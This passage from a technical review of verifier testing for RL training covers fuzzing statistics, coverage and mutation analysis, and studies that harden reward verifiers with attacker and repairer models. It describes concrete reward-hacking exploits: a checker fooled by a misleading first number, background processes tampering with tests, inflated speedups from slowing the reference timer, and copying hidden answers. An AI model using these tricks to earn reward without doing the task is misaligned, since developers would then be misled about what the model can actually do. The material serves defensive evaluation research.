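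This seems to conflict with the high reliability of coverage rankings in the split-half tests. Böhme and colleagues also found very strong agreement when they compared two random sets of 20 runs. But many of the fuzzers were almost tied. On one program, five fuzzers covered an average of between 638 and 641 regions of code. Fuzzers that close can easily swap places, and any swap counts as a changed ranking, but if two neighbours among 11 fuzzers swap, the Spearman correlation is still 1 − 12/1,320, or about 0.99. Madadi and colleagues also averaged the ranks over several programs, so chance differences on individual programs partly cancelled out.

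Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of runs that each fuzzer needs on one program:

n ≈ 1.80 / (Φ(P / (√2 × CV)) − 0.5)²

P is the size of the improvement as a percentage of the older fuzzer's average. CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the same average. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The constant 1.80 allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 5 percent risk of missing a real improvement.

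If coverage varies by 5 percent between runs, a 5 percent improvement takes about 27 runs to detect, a 2 percent improvement about 145 and a 1 percent improvement about 570. With twenty runs, the usual number on FuzzBench, a researcher can reliably detect only improvements of about 6 percent or more. If coverage varies by only 1 percent, ten runs are enough to detect a 2 percent improvement. The number of runs needed therefore depends on the program, and a researcher can estimate it from a few trial runs.

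Even the choice of average can change which fuzzer ranks first. In one of Bundt and colleagues' experiments, on the database program SQLite, Honggfuzz had the highest median coverage and AFL had the highest mean.

### Which comparisons can be trusted?

The most reliable claim is that a fuzzer found a particular bug. Anyone can rerun the input, and no statistics are needed once the program's developers have confirmed the fault. The evidence against fuzzer evaluations casts doubt on many claims that one fuzzer finds more bugs than another, but not on the bugs that developers have fixed.

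A comparison between two fuzzers is most convincing when the difference is large and appears in both coverage and bugs. Of the 45 pairs of fuzzers that Böhme and colleagues compared, just 11 differed very clearly on both measures (p ≤ 0.0001). For those pairs, coverage and bugs favored different fuzzers on only 4 percent of the programs, compared with 18 percent when only the difference in coverage had to be that clear.

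Böhme and colleagues recommend testing fuzzers on at least 10 programs, with at least 10 runs of 12 hours on each, and preferably 20 runs of 24 hours. The fuzzers being compared should have the same seeds, computing resources and measuring tools. If the claim is about a new technique, the baseline should be the same fuzzer without that technique, or with random choices in its place. Developers should tune their fuzzer on programs that are not in the final test.

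A coverage ranking that meets these conditions will probably hold on similar programs. It is also a moderately good guide to which fuzzers find more bugs. A ranking by bugs found must cover more programs to be equally stable. A win on a single program or a lead of one or two percent after a handful of runs is weak evidence, and so is a high score on planted bugs.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from testing C or C++ programs with coverage-guided fuzzers to find bugs that cause crashes or memory errors. Comparisons between fuzzers and policies on verifiers need at least as much care, because a fuzzer and a policy search more differently than two fuzzers do, and the oracle is less certain.

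## Do fuzzing coverage metrics carry over to reward functions?

Code coverage carries over only in part. It shows which parts of a verifier no test has reached, but a wrong answer can earn the reward on a path that correct answers also take. The first-number checker is an example:

```python
def first_number_check(output, key):
    numbers = re.findall(r"\d+", output)
    if not numbers:
        return 0
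    if int(numbers[0]) == key:
        return 1
    return 0
```

With 42 as the key, three ordinary outputs reach every branch:

| Output | Path through the checker | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | no number | 0 |
| "The answer is 40." | number, no match | 0 |
| "The answer is 42." | number, match | 1 |
| "42 looks too high, so the answer is 40." | number, match | 1 |

The exploit in the last row takes the same branches as the correct answer, once each, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would not save it as a seed. Counting whole paths instead of branches wouldn't help, because the paths are identical too.

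The same thing happens in the real maths checker that Xin found accepting off-by-one answers when the key is large. With a key of 10,000, the answers "10000.0" and "10001" go through the same comparison, and both pass.

### Where code coverage still helps

A large grading harness has a lot of code that ordinary outputs never reach, such as code that handles parsing errors, timeouts and exceptions. A coverage report is an easy way to find the code that tests have missed. If no test has run into the time limit, nobody has checked whether the harness returns 0, returns 1 or hangs when that happens. Ray lists a missing timeout among common verifier mistakes.

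Coverage of the submitted program can also be useful. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) studied the correctness check in KernelBench, which runs each submission on a few random inputs and compares the results with a reference. GPU programs divide their data into blocks and need extra code to handle any leftover elements. KernelBench's inputs mostly divide evenly, so that code never runs. When the researchers planted faults in this kind of boundary handling, the check missed 22.9 percent of them. A branch-coverage report on the submissions would have shown which code never ran.

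### A missing check has no code to cover

Coverage is of little use when the fault is something the programmer left out. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. One task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but a run that sends one of them twice also passes, because the tests match each request to an expected share by its recipient and don't count the requests. Three published training methods that compute rewards from these tests would give the run with the duplicate full reward.

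Every line of the tests could run without revealing this problem, because the problem is a missing check. Abrich added one assertion about the number of new records to each of the two affected task templates. The new tests rejected all six runs with duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

Coverage can also miss timing faults. WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, uses a script in the page to set a flag when the agent changes a field it shouldn't. Submitting the form loads a new page, which erases the flag. When Abrich called the verifier once after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs that filled an extra field. Calling it after every field entry caught extra fields that came first, but the verifier still passed all eight runs in which a text or reference field came last. Tests could exercise both outcomes of the flag check and still miss this fault, because it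 depends on when the check runs.

### Parsed inputs, diversity and lists of flaws

Ray uses "coverage" to mean the share of outputs that a checker can parse. Low coverage is a useful warning, but high coverage means much less. For example, the first-number checker can parse any output that contains a digit.

The share of answers a checker parses also depends on the mix of inputs. Xin found set and interval notation in only 0.1 percent of the answers in the source data, so a checker that fails on all of them could still parse 99.9 percent. Xin therefore added 2,000 artificial answers and reported the share separately for each type. A developer should also compare the share with the false-acceptance rate. In Ray's tests, the SymPy checker had no false acceptances but parsed only 76 of 100 outputs, while math-verify parsed 90, so some of the SymPy checker's apparent strictness may just be a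 failure to read the output.

Another option is to measure how diverse the accepted outputs are. The number of exploits is a poor measure because, as with crashes, many can share one cause. When Ray's fuzzer kept its successful outputs and mutated them, the share of outputs that were exploits rose from between 51 and 89 percent to 100 percent in one round, although the checkers had no more bugs than before. Rewarding varied outputs would discourage this repetition.

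But answers with different wording can exploit the same flaw. "42 looks too high, so the answer is 40" and "42 people came, but the total is 17" both exploit the same line of code. A thousand ways to write a correct answer are also diverse, yet contain no exploit. To count distinct flaws, a developer would have to group the false acceptances by the fix that stops them, much as Klees and colleagues grouped crashes by bug fix.

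A developer can also count how many known kinds of flaw the search has looked for. Wang and colleagues turned BenchJack's eight flaw classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. They confirmed that the classes cover all the past incidents they reviewed, but the classes may not cover future ones. Some classes are also so broad that one test proves little about the whole class. "Evaluation logic gaps", for example, would include AppWorld's duplicate payment and many other mistakes. Wang and colleagues' automatic rules can find a dangerous function call in the grading code but are much less effective at finding logic errors.

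Abrich points out that audits often look for an exploit that changes the score, so even a thorough search may miss one that doesn't. The duplicate payment, for example, gets the same score as the correct run, and the error is visible only in the app's saved records.

### Planting faults in the verifier

Mutation analysis measures whether tests notice faults, which coverage does not. It makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. (A fuzzer mutates inputs, while mutation analysis mutates the program.) The changed copies are mutants, and a test kills a mutant if its result differs from the result on the original program. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill them. Testers call these equivalent mutants and leave them out:

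mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Consider a stricter maths checker:

```python
def final_answer_check(output, key):
    parts = output.split("Final answer:")
    if len(parts) != 2:
        return 0
    try:
        number = float(parts[1])
    except ValueError:
        return 0
    return int(number == key)
```

Four outputs reach every branch: "Final answer: 42", "Final answer: 40", "Final answer: forty" and "The answer is 42." These are the results for six mutants:

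| Change to the checker | Do the four outputs kill it? | An output that kills it |
|---|---|---|
| Return 1 if the marker is missing | Yes | "The answer is 42." |
| Return 1 if the number is unreadable | Yes | "Final answer: forty" |
| Accept numbers within 1 of the key | No | "Final answer: 43" |
| Accept any number from the key upwards | No | "Final answer: 43" |
| Allow the marker more than once | No | "Final answer: 42 Final answer: 40" |
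| Read the last part instead of the second | No | None, because there are always two parts |

The last mutant is equivalent, so the score is 2/5, or 40 percent, despite full branch coverage. Adding "Final answer: 43" raises it to 80 percent, and adding the output with two markers raises it to 100 percent.

Mutation analysis can also lead to the exploit in the first-number checker. One obvious mutant reads the last number instead of the first. The three ordinary outputs can't kill it because each contains at most one number. An output such as "42 looks too high, so the answer is 40" does kill it, and a developer who then looks at the original checker's verdict on that output will notice the bug.

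In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) planted 141,278 faults in seven ordinary programs. The best fuzzer, AFL++, executed the code containing 30.9 percent of the faults but detected only 8.8 percent. Most of the faults it reached but did not detect changed the program's behavior without crashing it, as a false acceptance does in a reward function.

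Testing one fuzzer with mutation analysis took about four years of processor time, although a short answer checker would take far less. Görz and colleagues cite estimates that 10 to 23 percent of mutants behave the same as the original program, and identifying them can take a lot of work. The method also relies on the assumption that tests that catch small faults will usually catch complicated ones. Görz and colleagues found some support for this, since 71 of 100 recent security vulnerabilities corresponded to one of the small changes they tested with.

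However, mutating the verifier can't expose every missing check. AppWorld's tests don't count payment requests, so a mutant has no such check to delete or weaken. A set of runs could kill every mutant of those tests without including a duplicate payment.

### Planting faults in correct solutions

The alternative is to treat the verifier as the test suite, planting the faults in correct solutions and counting how many it rejects. Abrich used this method on AppWorld, with hand-written changes to correct runs. The verifier rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, but only nine of the 15 runs in which a repeated action changed the data again. The combined rejection rate of about 97 percent (177 of 183) obscures the 60 percent rate for repeated actions.

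Abrich wrote the changes after reading the verifiers' code, so these percentages don't measure how often agents make such mistakes. The method can also produce changes similar to equivalent mutants. In nine WorkArena runs, Abrich left out a required field, but the form's default value was already correct, so the verifier correctly accepted the runs.

Du and colleagues automated the process for KernelBench. They made 10,303 small changes to correct programs for 188 problems and kept the 7,384 that they could prove detectable, by finding a valid input on which the changed program fails. The official check missed 16.9 percent of these, and the share depended heavily on the type of fault:

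| Type of fault | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as + instead of − | 8.7% |
| Indexing, such as swapped rows and columns | 14.4% |
| Boundary handling | 22.9% |
| Synchronization between parallel threads | 27.8% |
| Precision, such as rounding too early | 78.6% |

The check misses precision faults because it tolerates small errors. On one problem, the correct outputs average 0.0000025 and the check allows errors of up to 0.01, so a program that returns only zeros passes. Testing more random inputs of the same kind would not fix this.

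A mutation score can also show how much each part of a repair contributes. KernelBench-Verified, an improved version of the official check, uses four new kinds of input and a tighter tolerance. It caught 8.5 percentage points more faults than the official check. Du and colleagues found that the new inputs contributed 4.0 points and the tolerance 4.5, a split that its developers had been unable to calculate.

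The share of faults caught is misleading without a count of false rejections. Du and colleagues' reconstruction of a published fuzzing method caught 86.2 percent of the faults but also rejected correct programs 107 times. Its inputs were sometimes so large that ordinary rounding differences exceeded the tolerance.

### Measures of test-suite thoroughness in code RL

Developers who train models on coding tasks need to know which tasks have weak tests. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, treats each test suite as a classifier and measures the share of correct solutions it accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. Its tests score 100 percent on both measures for the collected solutions. This standard is strict, but it can't show whether the tests would reject kinds of wrong solutions that are missing from the collection.

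Researchers also use mutation scores to train models that write tests. *MIST-RL* (2026) argues that these scores suit verifiers better than line coverage, because they measure whether tests can tell correct behaviour from subtle bugs. *Ockhamareto* (2026) gives each test credit for the additional mutants it kills, so a redundant test gets little. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a model writes a patch and a test together, and its reward depends partly on whether the test rejects incorrect patches. Some of these incorrect patches are altered versions of the model's own patch, and others are from its other attempts at the same issue. Those attempts are probably closer than small artificial changes to what a policy would submit during training.

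In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied how well these scores predict whether tests catch real bugs. They had 11 language models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. The models worked from the corrected code, and a test counted as catching the bug if it passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

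Models whose tests had higher branch coverage and mutation scores also caught more bugs. The correlation was 0.86 for both metrics, but the comparison has only 13 data points, and two of the models count twice because they ran in two modes. Among tests by the same model, the correlations were weak. The metrics can therefore help a developer choose a model to write tests, but they are a poor guide to which of its test suites are weak.

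When the models worked from the faulty code, coverage no longer predicted bug detection, even in comparisons between models. In one case, a faulty method reported that two identical texts were different because the program stored them in different formats. The model treated this as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. Similarly, if a model writes tests from a faulty reference solution, those tests could cover the whole program and still reward the wrong answer.

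The attacks in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* measure the weakness of tests more directly. The results depend on the attacker, but an accepted wrong solution proves that the tests are weak, whether or not a score predicts real bugs.

### Neuron coverage for learned reward models

Code coverage is almost useless when the verifier is a neural network, since nearly every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of the network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons. The same input activates four of them at a threshold of 0, for 67 percent coverage, but only one at a threshold of 0.75, for 17 percent.

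Early studies cast doubt on the link between neuron coverage and faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the first successes probably came from searching for inputs that fool the network, not from high coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reaches the conclusion in its title.

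Harel-Canada and colleagues then built 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, using a method designed to raise coverage. Only 2 of 64 comparisons showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that several newer coverage measures were also poor indicators of faults.

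Two later studies are more favourable. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) looked only at pathways important to the network's decisions. Tests that covered more of them failed more often in every model studied. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, activate different neurons from normal prompts. A detector that used these activations was 93.6 percent accurate. Such a detector can help spot a known kind of attack, but the result doesn't show that inactive neurons indicate undiscovered flaws.

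Work from 2026 has mostly strengthened the doubts. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They added slightly altered texts to a set of normal inputs, comparing texts that made the model give a wrong answer with texts that did not. The texts that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 percent more than the harmless ones. With a low threshold, normal inputs alone activated every neuron in BERT, so adding texts could not raise coverage further. Using coverage to guide the search produced slightly more errors, though the paper reports the increase as 3.35 percent in one place and 4.56 percent in another.

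Ren and colleagues found that coverage was better at measuring diversity. It ranked three sets of inputs in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. But this test assumes that a more diverse set should always have higher coverage, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

Kim and colleagues also found that NLC, a leading measure based on how widely neuron outputs vary, can fall when tests are added. Suppose two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two tests with values of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

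None of these studies tested a reward model. An exploit of a reward model is a bad answer that gets a high score. It may well activate the same neurons as a good answer, just as the first-number exploit takes the same branches as a correct answer. A developer who uses a judge model through an API usually can't see its neuron activations.

### What each metric can justify

Most of the metrics can suggest what to test next, but only some of them support a comparison between two searches:

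| Metric | Guides a search? | Compares two searches? |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | Yes, towards code that no test has reached | Only on large harnesses, since small checkers soon reach 100% |
| Share of inputs parsed | Yes, towards formats that the checker can't read | No, but it shows whether a search tested more than the parser |
| Diversity of accepted outputs | Yes, away from repeats of one exploit | Only after grouping exploits by cause |
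| Known flaw classes | Yes, as a checklist | Roughly, if both searches test each class equally hard |
| Mutation score | Yes, because each surviving mutant suggests a test | Yes, on the same mutants and with false rejections counted |
| Results on collected solutions | Yes, towards the kinds of wrong solution that pass | Compares test suites, on the same solutions |
| Neuron coverage | Slightly at best | No |

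None of these metrics justifies stopping fuzzing. Du and colleagues chose five inputs per KernelBench problem that together caught every detectable fault they had planted. When they chose the inputs using only half of the faults, the inputs caught 96.6 percent of the other half. Both halves came from the same rules for changing programs, and those rules cover mistakes in calculation, not attempts to interfere with grading. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether the inputs can catch a submission that overwrites the KernelBench timer.

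## Do hardened verifiers hold against stronger attackers?

Hardened verifiers hold up fairly well against stronger models, but much worse if those models can see the grading code. The evidence comes mainly from two studies by overlapping teams. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues built a loop in which one language model attacks a verifier and another repairs it. In October, Chong Zeng, Ziqian Zhong and others extended the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moving the grader out of the agent's workspace and also testing attackers that could read the verifier's code.

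### How many tasks need hardening?

The two studies give different totals for the audit described earlier, which covers five collections of command-line tasks. The data first appeared in April in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which released a dataset of exploitable tasks. All three publications report the same 3,632 successful exploits.

| Publication | Tasks audited | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable in the SETA collection | Exploitable in Terminal Bench 2.0 |
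|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 1,860 | 331 | 241 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 | 238 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 | 238 | 47 of 89 |

The counts of audited tasks differ because some of the collections overlap, and the total of 1,968 includes 108 shared tasks twice. Without the duplicates, the June figure would be 323 of 1,860, or 17 percent instead of 16.

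None of the papers explains why the number of exploitable tasks rose to 409. The SETA count is the same in June and October, so all 86 additional tasks come from the Terminal Bench family. The number of exploits did not change, so new exploits can't explain the increase. Bercovich and colleagues report that the 3,632 exploits came from a second round of attacks on 395 candidate tasks, so those exploits can't cover 409 tasks. The October paper may count some tasks as exploitable based on other evidence, or one of the figures may be wrong. A range of 17 to 22 percent is reliable enough for the audit as a whole, but the figures for Terminal Bench 2.0 (15 and 53 percent) are too far apart to rely on.

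### The attack-and-repair loop

The loop that Zhong and colleagues designed has three roles: an attacker, a repairer and a solver. The solver first tries each task up to four times with the original verifier, and the researchers drop any task it never solves. Each round then has three steps:

1. **Attack.** The attacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and it can read summaries of the ones that failed. If all three fail, the loop labels the task "robust" and stops.
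2. **Repair.** The repairer studies the successful attack and edits the verifier to reject it.
3. **Validation.** The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited verifier. If it passes, the loop keeps the edit. Otherwise the loop discards the edit, and the repairer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds. Each repair closes the route the attacker has just used, so the attacker has to find another one in the next round. For the first eight rounds, the attacker can read the verifier's code, which gives a weak model a chance of finding flaws that a stronger model might find without the code.

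The solver is necessary because a repairer can stop every attack by rejecting everything. Zhong and colleagues showed this by accident in the KernelBench experiment when, to save time, they replaced the solver with the benchmark's own reference solution, which always takes the same approach. One repair, aimed at submissions that inspect the verifier while it runs, also broke a standard PyTorch function for compiling custom GPU code. The task instructions recommend this function, but the reference solution doesn't use it, so the check passed and the loop kept the repair. The final verifier rejected every honest solution from both models used for testing.

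The researchers then showed the repairer one honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The repairer relaxed two defences, after which the verifier accepted 98 percent of the honest solutions from one model and 92 percent from the other while still blocking all the test attacks.

### Zero successful attacks on KernelBench

Gemini 3 Flash served as both the attacker and the repairer. The test attackers were two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They got a description of one of 15 publicly reported exploits in some attempts and no hints in others. An attack succeeded if the verifier reported a speedup of at least 12x.

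Zhong and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the loop. In some, the attacker couldn't read the verifier's code. In others, repairers working on different tasks couldn't share their repairs.

| Loop used for hardening | Gemini, published exploits | Gemini, no hints | Opus, published exploits | Opus, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% | 44% | 61% |
| Blind attacker, no sharing | 52% | 20% | 44% | 61% |
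| Blind attacker, shared repairs | 6% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Source-aware attacker, no sharing | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Source-aware attacker, shared repairs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows that a verifier labelled "robust" can still be exploited. That loop stopped after two rounds because its attacker had no new attacks to try, and it labelled the verifier robust. Opus then succeeded exactly as often as it had against the original verifier.

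The zeros in the last row all come from one verifier. The 100 KernelBench tasks in the experiment share grading code, so Zhong and colleagues evaluated only the version from task 001 (fast matrix multiplication). That version contained repairs from 13 other tasks. Few verifiers will receive repairs from so many other tasks, because most benchmarks have different tests for each task.

Progress was also uneven. With the two excessive defences relaxed, the round 2 verifier let through 2 percent of Gemini's unhinted attacks, while the round 5 verifier let through 61 percent. Before that change, the round 5 verifier blocked all of these attacks, but it also rejected every honest solution.

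Blind attackers missed a flaw in the verifier for a different KernelBench task. The verifier calculates the speedup by dividing the reference solution's running time by the submission's, so slowing down the reference raises the score as effectively as speeding up the submission. Source-aware attackers exploited this twice, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 blind attempts did so, and a developer who had seen only those attempts would not have known about the flaw. But a blind attacker could still think of the trick, because it doesn't depend on any detail of the code.

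The evaluation also gives attackers no feedback. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier. They argue that this is fair because a blind attacker would submit the same thing whichever version it faced. That is true of a single attempt, but a policy in training learns from its scores. It also makes far more attempts. Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs included tens of thousands, compared with 49 unhinted attacks per model in this evaluation.

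### Smaller gains on Terminal Bench

Terminal Bench is a harder test because its tasks range from repairing software to configuring servers, and each has its own checks. Zhong and colleagues hardened 77 of the tasks and attacked them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack success rate fell from 39 to 17 percent without hints, but only from 50 to 39 percent with published exploits.

The eight published exploits all interfere with programs or settings that the grader depends on, and in this experiment the agent and the grader shared a container. The most successful exploit leaves a background process running to tamper with the tests. It worked in 87 percent of attempts before hardening and 73 percent after.

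Hardening also reduced the share of honest attempts that passed from 76 to 65 percent. In one task, the agent has to debug a logistic regression program. The repairer added a test that compares the program's gradients with a reference. The test stops an attacker from faking the result, but it also rejects honest solutions that change the objective, for instance by adding regularization.

Hardening with a blind attacker raised the success rate of the published exploits from 43 to 51 percent, measured after the researchers used a language model to filter out honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the blind attacker never tried the kind of interference these exploits use, so the repairs left it possible and added more code for it to target.

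Some tasks can't be repaired by editing the verifier. One task asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no test of the final state can distinguish the two.

### Moving the grader out of reach

Many of the remaining attacks were possible only because the agent and the grader shared a container. FrontierSWE, one of the benchmarks that BenchJack exploited, has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that the agent could write to the folder from which the system later reads the reward.

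Zeng and colleagues therefore separate the agent's work from grading before any repairs begin. They run the reference solution in a disposable container and record the files it changes as the initial output list. The agent then works in one container, and the system copies only the listed files into a fresh container for grading. The initial list is deliberately broad, and later repairs can shorten it.

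Separating the verifier from the agent's environment limits what a task can measure. Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks, offers a separate verifier as an option, but it can check only the files copied to it, not running processes. A task that requires starting a server would have to save evidence of the running server to a file, and the agent might be able to fake that evidence.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, estimated how much separation helps by checking whether it alone would have prevented each of 419 exploit episodes from public agent runs on 178 tasks. For four kinds of flaw, it would have blocked the exploits on 82 to 95 percent of the affected tasks: access to hidden information, changes to trusted files, smuggled inputs and forged rewards. It would have blocked none of the exploits that relied on weak success criteria or on a verifier that awards credit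 when a check breaks down. These estimates come from past attacks, and an agent blocked from one exploit may look for another.

Zheng and colleagues also describe two runs that got full marks from a separated verifier without doing the task as intended. In one, the agent submitted a mathematical proof in Lean along with a setting that turned off the check the verifier relied on. In the other, it found the hidden answers online and copied them.

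When the grader has to run the submitted code, separate containers are not enough. Zeng and colleagues moved KernelBench's timing into a process outside the one that runs the submission. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes a stricter design for hidden tests, in which the submitted code runs in a restricted area, each test returns only its own answer, and nothing else the code prints can affect the result.

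### Repeated repair against a single repair

After separation, Zeng and colleagues ran a similar loop for up to 15 rounds. On Terminal Bench, the attacker and repairer was GPT-5.6-Luna, and the attacker could read the verifier's code in every round. A repair had to pass three checks:

- A reviewing model looked for changes that weakened the tests or altered the task.
- Every known honest solution for the task had to pass again.
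- A solver that had not seen the verifier or the reference had to solve the task from the original instructions.

The last check can catch mistakes that the known solutions miss. In an image classification task, a repair shortened the output list, and all 11 known solutions still passed. The new solver's program needed a file that was no longer on the list, so it failed. The repairer restored the file and kept the new defences.

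Three stronger models then attacked 102 hardened tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. A language-model judge confirmed that the successful attempts were exploits. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Attacker | Sees the verifier's code? | Original | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | No | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Yes | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
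| Claude Opus 5 | No | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

Honest success rates stayed within about two percentage points of their original levels, which is much better than in the June experiment. This was mostly because of the three checks. Without them, Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 91 to 71 percent.

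Separating the grader did little against attackers who could read the code, but it was very effective against published exploits. Opus 5's success rate with those exploits fell from 95 to 18 percent after separation, and to 5 percent after the repairs. When Zeng and colleagues ran the repair loop without separation, the rate was still 82 percent, so patching individual exploits was a poor substitute for separation.

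The researchers also tested whether repeated repair is better than one thorough repair. For the single repair, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier and had the repairer deal with them all at once. These are the results against Opus 5:

| Method | Blind attacks | Source-aware attacks | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Single repair, with the three checks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
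| Single repair, without the checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated repair, with the three checks | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated repair did better, but its model calls cost about $153 for 105 tasks, compared with $25 for the single repair, so some of the advantage may come from the extra compute.

One task suggests that repeating the attack and repair itself matters. The agent has to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. Both the single repair and the repeated version added tests that relied on a comparison function a submission could replace. The single repair left this weakness in place, but in the repeated version the attacker exploited it in the next round and the repairer removed it. Opus 5, with access to the code, then beat the verifier from the single repair in all three attempts and the one from the repeated version in none. BenchJack likewise found new exploits when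 it attacked patched benchmarks again.

Later rounds brought smaller gains. Opus 5's source-aware success rate fell from 96 to 77 percent in the first two rounds, but only from 67 to 63 percent in the last five. Its blind success rate hardly changed after round 5.

### Hardened against whom?

"Hardened" has a different meaning in each of these results, because the attackers, their access and their budgets differ. The table gives success rates after hardening, and ranges cover the different attackers:

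| Study and tasks | Attackers | Access | Attempts per attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 | Blind | 49 on one task | 0% |
| Zhong and colleagues, Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blind | 3 on each of 77 tasks | 17% |
| Zhong and colleagues, Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blind, with published exploits | 8 on each of 77 tasks | 39% |
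| Zeng and colleagues, Terminal Bench | Sol, Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blind | 3 on each of 102 tasks | 8–12% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Terminal Bench | The same three | Source-aware | 3 on each of 102 tasks | 40–63% |
| Zeng and colleagues, KernelBench | The same three | Blind | 3 on each of 53 tasks | 0–2% |
| Zeng and colleagues, KernelBench | The same three | Source-aware | 3 on each of 53 tasks | 44–81% |
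| Zeng and colleagues, SETA | The same three | Blind | 3 on each of 155 tasks | 20–35% |
| Zeng and colleagues, SETA | The same three | Source-aware | 3 on each of 155 tasks | 66–74% |

On KernelBench, blind attackers almost never beat the October verifiers, much as in June, but attackers who could read the code often did. The June study tested its final verifier only against blind attackers, so that verifier may have similar weaknesses despite the zeros in its results.

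The October study used 102 Terminal Bench tasks, all of which Luna could both solve and exploit, so the loop could find something to repair in each one. It might do worse on tasks whose flaws only a stronger model can find.

In one KernelBench case, the loop accepted five repairs, failed to find another exploit and labelled the verifier robust. Opus 5 then found an exploit that moved the calculation to a processor the timer did not measure.

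Success per attempt also understates how many tasks remain exploitable. With access to the code, Opus 5 succeeded in 63 percent of attempts on Terminal Bench, but it exploited 72 percent of the tasks at least once in three tries. The second figure matters more for training, because a policy makes many attempts at a task and GRPO can reinforce a single success.

The rows that apply to a policy in training depend on what it can learn about the verifier. Like a blind attacker, it normally sees only the task and its working environment, and separation keeps the grading files out of its reach. But it may have read the code of a public benchmark during earlier training, and it can work out some of the rules from thousands of scores. A policy could therefore exploit more than the blind attackers did. The source-aware results don't predict what it will exploit, because these attackers had instructions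 to cheat and a policy may never try. Neither study trained a policy against its hardened verifiers, and Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment for future work.

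## What can be claimed when a search finds no exploit?

When a search finds no exploit, a developer can claim an upper limit on how often the verifier wrongly accepts the kind of output the search tried. The limit depends on the number of tests and how independent they were, and it may stop applying once training changes what the policy writes.

### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a share p of wrong outputs, and a developer tests n wrong outputs picked independently at random. The verifier rejects all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

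p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If p were any higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. The approximation is good from about 30 tests. It comes from taking the earlier rule of thumb, that seeing an exploit takes about 3/p attempts, and solving for p. Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that no trial participant had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

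Ray's strict verifiers accepted no wrong outputs, which gives these limits:

| Strict verifier | Wrong outputs tested | Upper limit on the false-acceptance rate | False acceptances this allows per million wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
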